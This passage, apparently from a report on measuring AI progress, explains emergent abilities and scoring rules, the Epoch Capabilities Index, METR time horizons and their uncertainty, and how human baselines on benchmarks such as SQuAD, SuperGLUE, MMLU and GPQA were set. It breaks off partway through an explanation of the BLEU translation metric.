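Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones seem to acquire it abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring rule can produce this effect, and Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, build on their argument. A language model's loss L on a token is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is e^(−L). If an answer needs T correct tokens, then

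accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT)

The same p^k relationship applies when the steps are the T tokens of an answer. The per-token loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but accuracy stays near zero until the loss is down to a few times 1/T, and then it rises steeply. Accuracy reaches 37% when the loss equals 1/T.

When a multiplication problem has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. A benchmark that scores only whole answers would therefore show almost no ability in a model that already gets half the digits right.

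A jump can also come from testing too few models. Developers usually train an open model at only three to five sizes, which leaves wide gaps in the curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled those gaps by combining 77 models from 21 families. They extracted a few general measures of ability from the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, and the first measure accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-curve when plotted against these measures. Data from models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, were enough to predict this curve.

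These findings make jumps easier to predict, but not necessarily less important. An invoice total with four of its five digits correct is useless, so for an accountant the ability still arrives abruptly. Changing the scale also can't explain every unexpected result. On some tasks, scores fall for a while as models get larger, and no change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can turn that into a steady rise.

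### Gaps that close on one scale and widen on another

Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms make useful compute grow exponentially for both, but faster for the leader. They prove that on any bounded score that never falls as compute grows, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks towards zero. Such a score must approach a limit as compute grows, and both developers approach the same limit, the leader sooner.

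On an unbounded measure whose growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)). Very little grows that slowly. Raising compute from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP would increase log(log(compute)) by only 0.7. Fogelson and colleagues find that log(1/error), which is proportional to the number of nines in a figure such as 99.9%, rises linearly with log(compute). On that scale, the leader's advantage grows as long as its compute advantage does.

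Suppose two developers start with the same 8% error per step, but the leader halves its error every year and the follower every two years. After six years, the leader succeeds on 88% of 100-step tasks and the follower on 37%. After ten years the figures are 99% and 78%, and after 20 years both are above 99%. At a 50% success rate, the leader can complete tasks 8 times as long as the follower can after six years, 32 times as long after ten and about 1,000 times as long after 20. Someone who watched only the success rates on 100-step tasks would wrongly conclude that the leader had stopped improving and the follower had caught up.

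The same analysis estimates how much more compute each halving of the error requires. When the error is small, it is roughly LT, so halving it means halving L, the part of the loss that training can remove. If L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, halving L takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues take α from the Chinchilla study, which analysed how loss depends on compute, and get a factor of about 90.

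With compute growing four- to sixfold a year, the added compute alone would halve the error every 2.5 to 3.25 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that better software also cuts the compute needed for a given ability to about a sixth each year. Together, the two would halve the error every 15 to 17 months.

That rate can be checked against task length. If each step fails with probability ε, the length of task that a model completes with probability q is

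n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

Fogelson and colleagues take this result from Sinha and colleagues. It implies that halving the error per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. Task lengths should therefore also double every 15 to 17 months, but METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. The factor of 90 describes training to predict text. It leaves out later training in reasoning and tool use, and an agent's ability to notice and fix its own mistakes. The model of independent steps is therefore better for explaining why task length can grow exponentially than for predicting how fast it will grow.

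The right scale depends on what the user values. Suppose an insurer loses £1,000 on every wrong settlement and settles 10,000 claims a year. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves £100,000, and cutting it from 1% to 0.5% saves only £50,000, so the plain error rate is the right measure. But if the insurer wants the system to run as long as possible between mistakes, the two improvements are equally valuable in proportion, because each doubles the number of claims settled between mistakes.

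Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with an example of two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so improvement for that engineer stops at a 100% success rate. The other wants to give the AI longer and longer projects at a tolerable error rate, and the gains from doing so have no obvious limit.

Chess shows how this affects comparisons with people. In a simple model without draws, a player of strength s beats one of strength r with probability s/(s + r). An engine 100 times as strong as the world champion would win about 99% of its games against the champion, and one 1,000 times as strong would win about 99.9%. The second engine would win about 91% of its games against the first, but it is hardly better for anyone who only wants to beat people.

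### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's capability scale. It treats each benchmark as a ruler that covers only part of the range and uses models that took several benchmarks to line the rulers up. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

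Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 80% on the older one and 20% on the newer one. The logit of 80% is 1.39, so A is 13.9 points above the older benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 below the newer one's. The newer benchmark is therefore 27.7 points harder. If model B takes only the newer test and scores 50%, it is 13.9 points more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 94% on the older test.

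Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities and difficulties, and gives a range of plausible values for each. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models.

Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing and for known errors in the questions:

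corrected score = (score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 70% on a test with four options per question into (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%. On the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, guessing is almost useless, but 43% of the problems had errors. Correcting for those errors turns a score of 50% into 50 / (100 − 43), or 88%. This second correction depends on someone having found the errors. With the 7% error rate that Epoch AI originally estimated, the same score would have become 54%.

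The formula determines only differences between capabilities, and stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change how well it fits. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In November 2026, its newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record.

How much a five-point gain raises a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Moving from 169 to 174 should raise a model's WeirdML score from about 87% to 91%. It should raise the ARC-AGI score by less than half a percentage point, since a model at either level should score above 99%.

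This also means saturated benchmarks contribute little to the estimate of a strong model's capability. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its corrected scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues also think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models still score near zero.

A single number can't describe models that are good at different things. The formula predicted scores that were too low for Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and too high for several of them on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. People are even harder to place on the scale. Most adults do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles that are difficult for models, but little better than chance on specialist science questions, so their position would depend on the kind of test.

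### METR's time horizon

METR measures task length in human working time, a unit people can understand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

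Each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

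horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, which makes β about 0.56. The curve is so shallow that the model's expected success rate on 24-hour tasks is still 40%. A small error in the success rate therefore causes a large error in the horizon. If the model's true success rate at 12 hours were 55% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be about 17 hours.

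METR published estimates for individual models until May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal adds that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

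The horizon refers to human working time. Many readers mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone, an error that METR (2026) corrected in a January note on the measure's limitations. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours' work by a new employee or freelancer rather than by someone who knows the project. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

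The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. In METR's experiment, changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the results were better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which extends it toward longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles.

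*How to game the METR plot* gives an earlier example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the curve was also fitted to tasks of two to four hours, all of which the model failed. There were few tasks in either range.

Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since a task can end up among the longest because someone was unusually slow at it. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

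The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 changes the date of reaching a given horizon by about five months.

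However, a new set of tasks can change the slope. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For a horizon to grow from two hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 6.4 doublings, or 2.9 years at the old rate and 2.3 at the new one.

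### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is p^k with each minute as a step, and h is both the 50% horizon and a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The value of h also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is 32% of h, the 90% horizon is 15% of h, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of h.

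The model is attractive because it needs only one published number to give a horizon for any level of reliability. But curves with the same 50% horizon give very different horizons at high reliability. The table uses Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its third curve, the Weibull, generalises Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task. Here it passes through the same 50% and 80% horizons as the logistic curve.

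| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| Logistic | 12 hours | 1 hour | 11 seconds |
| Weibull | 12 hours | 1 hour | 4 seconds |

METR's estimate of about one hour for the 80% horizon is evidence against a constant failure rate, at least for this model. A mix of easy and hard tasks would explain the difference, because if the agent fails quickly on some kinds of task and rarely on others, its average success rate drops early and then declines slowly. When METR predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull curve did about as well as the logistic, so the data available in March 2026 did not show which was right.

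Repeated attempts provide more direct evidence. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also found that, across 26 models, repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

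Most failures therefore seem to happen because a task needs something the model cannot do, rather than because of random slips. This limits what the p^k calculation can predict. Running the agent again will often produce the same failure, and making it a little more careful at every step won't give it a skill it lacks.

### Noise near the ceiling

Scales based on the error rate magnify small differences between high scores, including differences caused by faulty questions and luck. Suppose 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong and no model matches them. If a model's true error halves twice, from 2% to 0.5%, its observed error falls only from 4.9% to 3.5%, or about half a halving.

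Correcting for the wrong answer keys would take a very precise audit. An estimate of 2.5% wrong keys puts the better model's true error at 1.0%, while an estimate of 3.4% puts it at 0.09%, three and a half halvings lower.

Luck has a similar effect. On a test of 500 flawless questions, a model with a true error rate of 0.5% makes 2.5 mistakes on average, but about one time in 12 it makes none. Its logit and log(1/error) are then infinite. Epoch AI avoids this by treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, which keeps the values finite but arbitrarily limits how much evidence one perfect score can provide.

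Time horizons have the same problem at high success rates. Suppose the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives its true success rates, but 3% of tasks at every length are broken, so that even a faultless agent fails them. The observed success rates would then make the 50% horizon about 10% too short and the 80% horizon 25% too short. The 95% horizon would fall from 3 minutes 40 seconds to 43 seconds. There would be no 99% horizon, because no model could succeed more than 97% of the time.

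METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would depend heavily on broken tasks and on the choice of method. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. That is reasonable for the rate of growth, but it doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is, which a company that needs 99% reliability has to know.

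Removing the maximum from the scale also doesn't make the tasks harder. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the length of task that GPT-6 Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. The model nearly saturated the test suite, so the paper could only narrow the estimate to between eight minutes and one hour.

### What a straight line on the new scale means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the ECI scale arbitrary and says that only relative changes in its slope are informative. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the index both failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. A score of 174 would have given a forecaster no reason to expect either result.

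Converting the points into time horizons is one way to give them meaning. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's horizons, and it explained 85% of the variation among models. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 19 points above GPT-5, which would be 3.8 doublings. Applied to GPT-5's horizon, those doublings give 32 hours on METR's original task suite and 49 hours on the expanded one, and the reported working week falls between the two. The agreement is encouraging, but METR's horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so the two measures aren't independent.

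Equal distances on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The statistical model predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better with the flexible curve than with the straight line.

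Both scales have produced fairly straight lines over time. This is a real finding, because neither calculation uses release dates, so the method doesn't force progress to look steady. But the lines are fitted to past data, and METR's has already become steeper. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), compared with more than three times a year at the latest reported rate. The relationship between human time and difficulty also changes between two and 30 minutes, and it could change again among tasks lasting weeks or months.

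An unbounded scale also does not show where human-level performance lies. A 50% horizon of one working week means that a model completes half of the tasks that took successful experts a week. It does not measure how many experts would have failed, because METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times. When ErnestScribbler accounted for those failures, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

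## Where the human line comes from

The flat line that usually represents the human baseline on a chart comes from a separate experiment on people. The researchers decide whom to test, on how many items, under what conditions, and how to combine the answers. Each decision can move the line, and near the top of the scale a small move can change a forecast by years.

### One group of people, several baselines

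Suppose five people take a test, each gets 80% of the items right, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%. If the researchers count an item as right whenever at least three of the five get it right, the score is 94%. If one right answer out of five is enough, it is 99.97%.

Suppose also that models' scores on the test follow a simple logistic curve, with 50% in year 4 and a steepness k of 0.8. The models then reach a human score of p in year 4 + ln(p/(1 − p))/0.8.

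| Human baseline | Score | Year models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five people | 80% | 5.7 |
| Majority vote | 94% | 7.5 |
| At least one of the five is right | 99.97% | 14.1 |

Raising the human line from 80% to 84% delays the predicted crossing by four months, but raising it from 95% to 99% delays it by two years. Sampling error alone can move the line by four points if the human test is small. If people answer 95 of 100 items correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, which puts the crossing between years 6.6 and 8.7.

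Real people tend to miss the same items, so pooling their answers usually helps less than in this example, but the gain can still be large. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, the average crowd worker (someone paid online for small tasks) scored 77% and a panel scored 98%, according to a 2026 collection of human scores by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. On the curve above, those two scores are more than three years apart.

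Human scores also depend on test conditions. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, had people answer two-option questions about 960 pictures from ten benchmarks. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question scored 66.9%. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 81.0%. Of 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat the first group and six beat the second. On a subset of items, restoring the original answer options (up to five) lowered human scores by 16 to 21 points.

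A chart rarely gives readers enough information to account for such effects. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 gave no human score. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

### SQuAD: one worker against the others

SQuAD is a set of more than 100,000 reading questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. To set the human baseline, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected at least three answers to each test question from crowd workers. They treated the second answer as the human entry and scored it against the others. They paid the workers $9 an hour and recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes.

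The benchmark has two scores. Exact match gives credit only if an answer has the same words as a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 measures overlap with the same formula as the Dice coefficient, but counts shared words instead of shared pixels. If one worker selects "monsoon trough" and another selects "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match is 0 and F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67.

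People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. In most mismatches, as with "monsoon trough", the workers agreed on the answer but not on how much text to include. A model trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn how much text workers usually select, and so score higher than they do without reading any better.

Other measurements of human performance on SQuAD gave different scores. For version 1.1, the usual human F1 score was 91.2%. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark, used another method and measured human performance on SQuAD at 80.7%, compared with SQuAD's own figure of 90.5%. The best published model at the time scored 77.8%, which was about 3 points below human level by the NewsQA measurement and about 13 points below by SQuAD's.

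The crossing date also depended on the choice of score. Some systems had passed people on exact match by June 2018, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the crossing on F1 to September of that year. In the successor, *SQuAD 2.0*, about half the test questions have no answer in the paragraph. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer, which gave a human F1 score of 89.5%. They noted that the older method, which used a single person's answer, had probably underestimated human performance. Models passed the new human score in March 2019.

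By then there was good evidence that a high SQuAD score did not require careful reading. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gave the correct answer, John Elway, but the added sentence said Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A leading model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

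When the researchers chose the most damaging of up to five such sentences for each model, the average F1 score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. The same procedure lowered people's scores by 13 points, but much of that drop came from picking the worst of several attempts, since people make occasional mistakes anyway. With one randomly chosen sentence, people's scores fell by 3.4 points and the models' scores by about 29.

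The experiment shows that a model close to the human score in 2017 could lack an ability that almost every person who took the test had. It is weak evidence of how well current models read, because the systems tested were small, specialised and trained on SQuAD itself, and today's general models are far more capable.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE: a line made from several methods

GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks, appeared in 2018 without a human baseline for the whole suite. Nangia and Bowman supplied one in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). Crowd workers practised on 20 examples of a task, and those who got at least 65% right went on to the real items. The researchers took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 items per task. The resulting score was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model in late May. By early July, a model had reached 88.4.

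Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative, and their data support this. Their crowd workers scored 4.9 points lower at judging whether sentences are grammatical than the linguistics PhD students in an earlier study. The gap between humans and BERT also widened from 6.6 points to 10.2 (93.7 versus 83.5) on items where all five workers agreed. BERT had also trained on far more examples than the workers saw. It beat people at spotting duplicate questions after training on 364,000 examples, but scored below them after training on 1,000.

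In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with eight harder tasks, on which humans averaged 89.8. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's model of the same name passed this average on 29 December 2020, scoring 89.9. A combination of several DeBERTa models soon reached 90.3.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced each score in SuperGLUE's human average and found that the scores came from very different experiments. For some tasks, SuperGLUE's makers paid workers $23.75 an hour, admitted only those who did at least as well as the median in training, and used the majority answer of five workers. For a task on word meanings, they used an average of individual scores from an earlier study. For a task on news articles, the figure came from workers who earned about $3.60 an hour. Models were scored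 on the full tests, but people often answered only 100 items, 3% of the test in one case.

DeBERTa's average lead of half a point came from a total of four points across the eight tasks, and people still scored higher on five of them. The model's biggest advantage was nine points on MultiRC, a reading test, so a human score four points higher there would have erased its overall lead. MultiRC also had errors in its answer key. For a question about what changes an object's motion, Declerck and colleagues found "Mass of the object" marked true and "The object's mass" marked false.

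The choice of tasks mattered too. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean and added two diagnostic tests that the official average excludes. Humans then scored higher than DeBERTa, 88.7 to 87.6. The added tests caused this reversal, because DeBERTa still leads 89.9 to 89.1 on the geometric mean of the eight official tasks.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman language understanding had no firm basis. But they did not test whether better pay or training would have raised the human scores, and they acknowledge that the evidence does not show that people are better than the models either.

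### Expert lines: MMLU and GPQA

The human line most often drawn for MMLU, the 57-subject exam, is 89.8%, which is an estimate, not a measured score. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) bases it on 95th-percentile scores from the real exams that supplied questions, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and on "an educated guess" where no such score was available. The 89.8% therefore describes a hypothetical group with a top scorer in each subject. The crowd workers who took the test scored 34.5%.

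Leading models scored about 88% by mid-2024, so an error of two points in the guessed score for human experts was enough to change whether a chart showed the models above or below them.

GPQA's makers tested its 448 science questions on experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field. The experts scored 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average.

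Most charts use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had answered wrongly. This selection raises those experts' scores on the subset and lowers those non-experts' scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 81.2% for the original experts and 21.9% for the non-experts, who did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. New experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A lower score is expected without the selection effect, though the two groups may also have differed in skill or effort.

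### Human-level text prediction

Some forecasters looked for a human line on the task language models train on, predicting the next piece of a text. A common measure is perplexity, which equals e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words.

LAMBADA is a benchmark for predicting the last word of a passage. In *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues kept only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone, which guaranteed a high human score. OpenAI put human perplexity between 1 and 2 without giving a source. GPT-3's perplexity was 3.0.

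In 2020 the writer Gwern estimated from figures like these that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's. Gwern assumed that this loss would keep falling in proportion to compute^(−0.048), as GPT-3's general text-prediction loss had. Halving it would then take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which Gwern thought might become affordable between 2027 and 2038.

Lukas Finnveden objected that the loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster than the general loss, and that Gwern had ignored an expected change in the scaling law. The human figure also had no known source, which is enough to make the forecast almost meaningless, because the compute required depends so heavily on that figure. At Gwern's rate, going from a perplexity of 3.0 to 2.0 takes about 15,000 times as much compute, and going from 3.0 to 1.5 takes about a billion times as much. No finite amount would reach 1.0. When GPT-3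 saw a few examples first, its perplexity was 1.92, already inside the supposed human range.

Another widely quoted figure put human perplexity on ordinary text at 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. The figure came from fitting a curve that related these ratings to the perplexity of some weak models, then extrapolating it far beyond those models to the rating for human text.

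Shlegeris and colleagues then measured people directly. Sixty participants guessed the next token of web pages 18,530 times and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56%, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, since seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words. This may be because people were unfamiliar with the other tokens, but leaving those tokens out may also have biased the comparison. People also did worse than small models in a second experiment, which estimated perplexity from their bets on pairs of tokens, though it relied on stronger assumptions.

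Forecasters had therefore been predicting when models would reach a level that small models had already passed on ordinary web text. Passing it did not make those models as capable as people at other tasks.

### Replacing the line with a judge

A person who can predict only 29% of the next tokens still writes human text. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the Direct Approach for Epoch AI, which evaluates a model by how much of its output an expert judge must read to tell it from human work. They argue that if the model can produce a whole scientific paper that the judge can't tell from human work, it must be at least as competent at writing papers as the people it imitates.

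The method links this length to the model's loss. Let L be the loss per token and E the part that no model can remove because human text is partly unpredictable. For an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely each text is to come from the model or from a person, each token shifts the logarithm of the odds by L − E on average. The number of tokens needed for a judge to reach confidence γ is then roughly

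tokens = s × (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / (L − E)

Here s is the slowdown, or how many times as much text a human judge needs as the ideal judge. If L − E is 0.1 and the required confidence is 90%, the ideal judge needs about 18 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 880.

Doubling the length requires halving L − E, which takes about 90 times as much compute under the Chinchilla scaling law. Going from a 50-token message to a 5,000-token paper would therefore take about ten trillion times as much. Barnett and Besiroglu treat such results as a soft upper bound, because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from people. For example, a Go program can play very well in a style that no expert would mistake for a person's.

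The approach doesn't need a human score, but it depends on the slowdown, which is also a fact about people and which nobody had measured well. Barnett and Besiroglu's central range for it was about 10 to 290, and that uncertainty alone changes the estimated compute by a factor of more than a billion. They also had to guess how long a text must be before imitating it amounts to doing the work, and their central range was about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens. They called their estimate highly speculative and suggested experiments to measure the slowdown, which would at least make this part of the forecast testable.

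### Equal scores, different mistakes

Even with a fair baseline, people and a model with the same score may make different mistakes, as in the insurance example. If a person and a model each get 90 of 100 items right and their mistakes are unrelated, one will be right and the other wrong on about 18 items.

Kang and colleagues compared mistakes item by item. Each of their 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most people got wrong even with unlimited viewing time. For the 11 strongest conversational models, three-quarters of these items came from three benchmarks that make up less than a third of the test. Some involve tiny details in large images, which people may have been unable to make out on a fixed-size screen. On V*, one of the three benchmarks, people scored 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%.

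The models' mistakes were more scattered. Of 518 items that people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strong models. A single model could therefore be unreliable on questions that are easy for people, even though nearly every such question was answered correctly by at least three of the 11. People and models that fail on different items can also catch each other's mistakes, so a model may be a useful checker before it reaches the human score, and people may still be useful checkers afterwards.

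### Reporting standards and a common scale

Wei and colleagues reviewed existing human baselines in 2025 and concluded that they are not rigorous or well documented enough for firm comparisons with AI. They published a checklist for improving baselines, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab recommends as a standard.

Other proposals set out what such a record should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline. Declerck and colleagues add pay, training and each participant's answers, so that others can recalculate the average, the best score or a majority vote. For picture questions,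 Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same items, options and scoring, and letting people zoom in where small details matter.

Better records would also help forecasters combine baselines from different tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried combining baselines in 2026 by treating groups of people as models and placing them on Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

| Group or model | Capability |
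|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data. The Lab extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that models would match the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028.

That range leaves out much of the uncertainty about the human line. Most groups had only two to four scores. The top-performer group had two, both 90%, one from the best player of a geography game and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's score covered a whole mathematics benchmark, but the Lab applied it to the hardest fifth of the difficulty levels, where a medallist would probably do worse.

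The Lab warns that matching experts on these tests does not mean a model can replace them at work, which involves ambiguity, social context and long projects. The Lab also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that are easy for people and hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average person ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. The Lab thinks gaps in the data probably explain this ranking, since most of the average person's scores came from common-sense tests, while the skilled generalists' scores came almost entirely from difficult scientific ones.

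## Overlap scores and the claim of human parity in translation

A sentence can have many good translations, but an overlap score measures how closely a system's output matches one person's translation. A perfect score is therefore an unrealistic target, and a higher score among the best systems may not mean a better translation.

### How BLEU works

BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations, called references. If the reference is "The talks broke down on Friday because neither side would compromise" and a system writes "Negotiations collapsed on Friday because neither party would budge", a bilingual reader would accept either.

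The calculation starts with the share of the candidate's words that also appear in the reference. Each word counts only as many times as it appears in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by repeating "the". Here five of the nine words match. The same calculation for longer sequences gives three matches out of eight for two-word sequences, two out of seven for three-word sequences and one out of six for four-word sequences.

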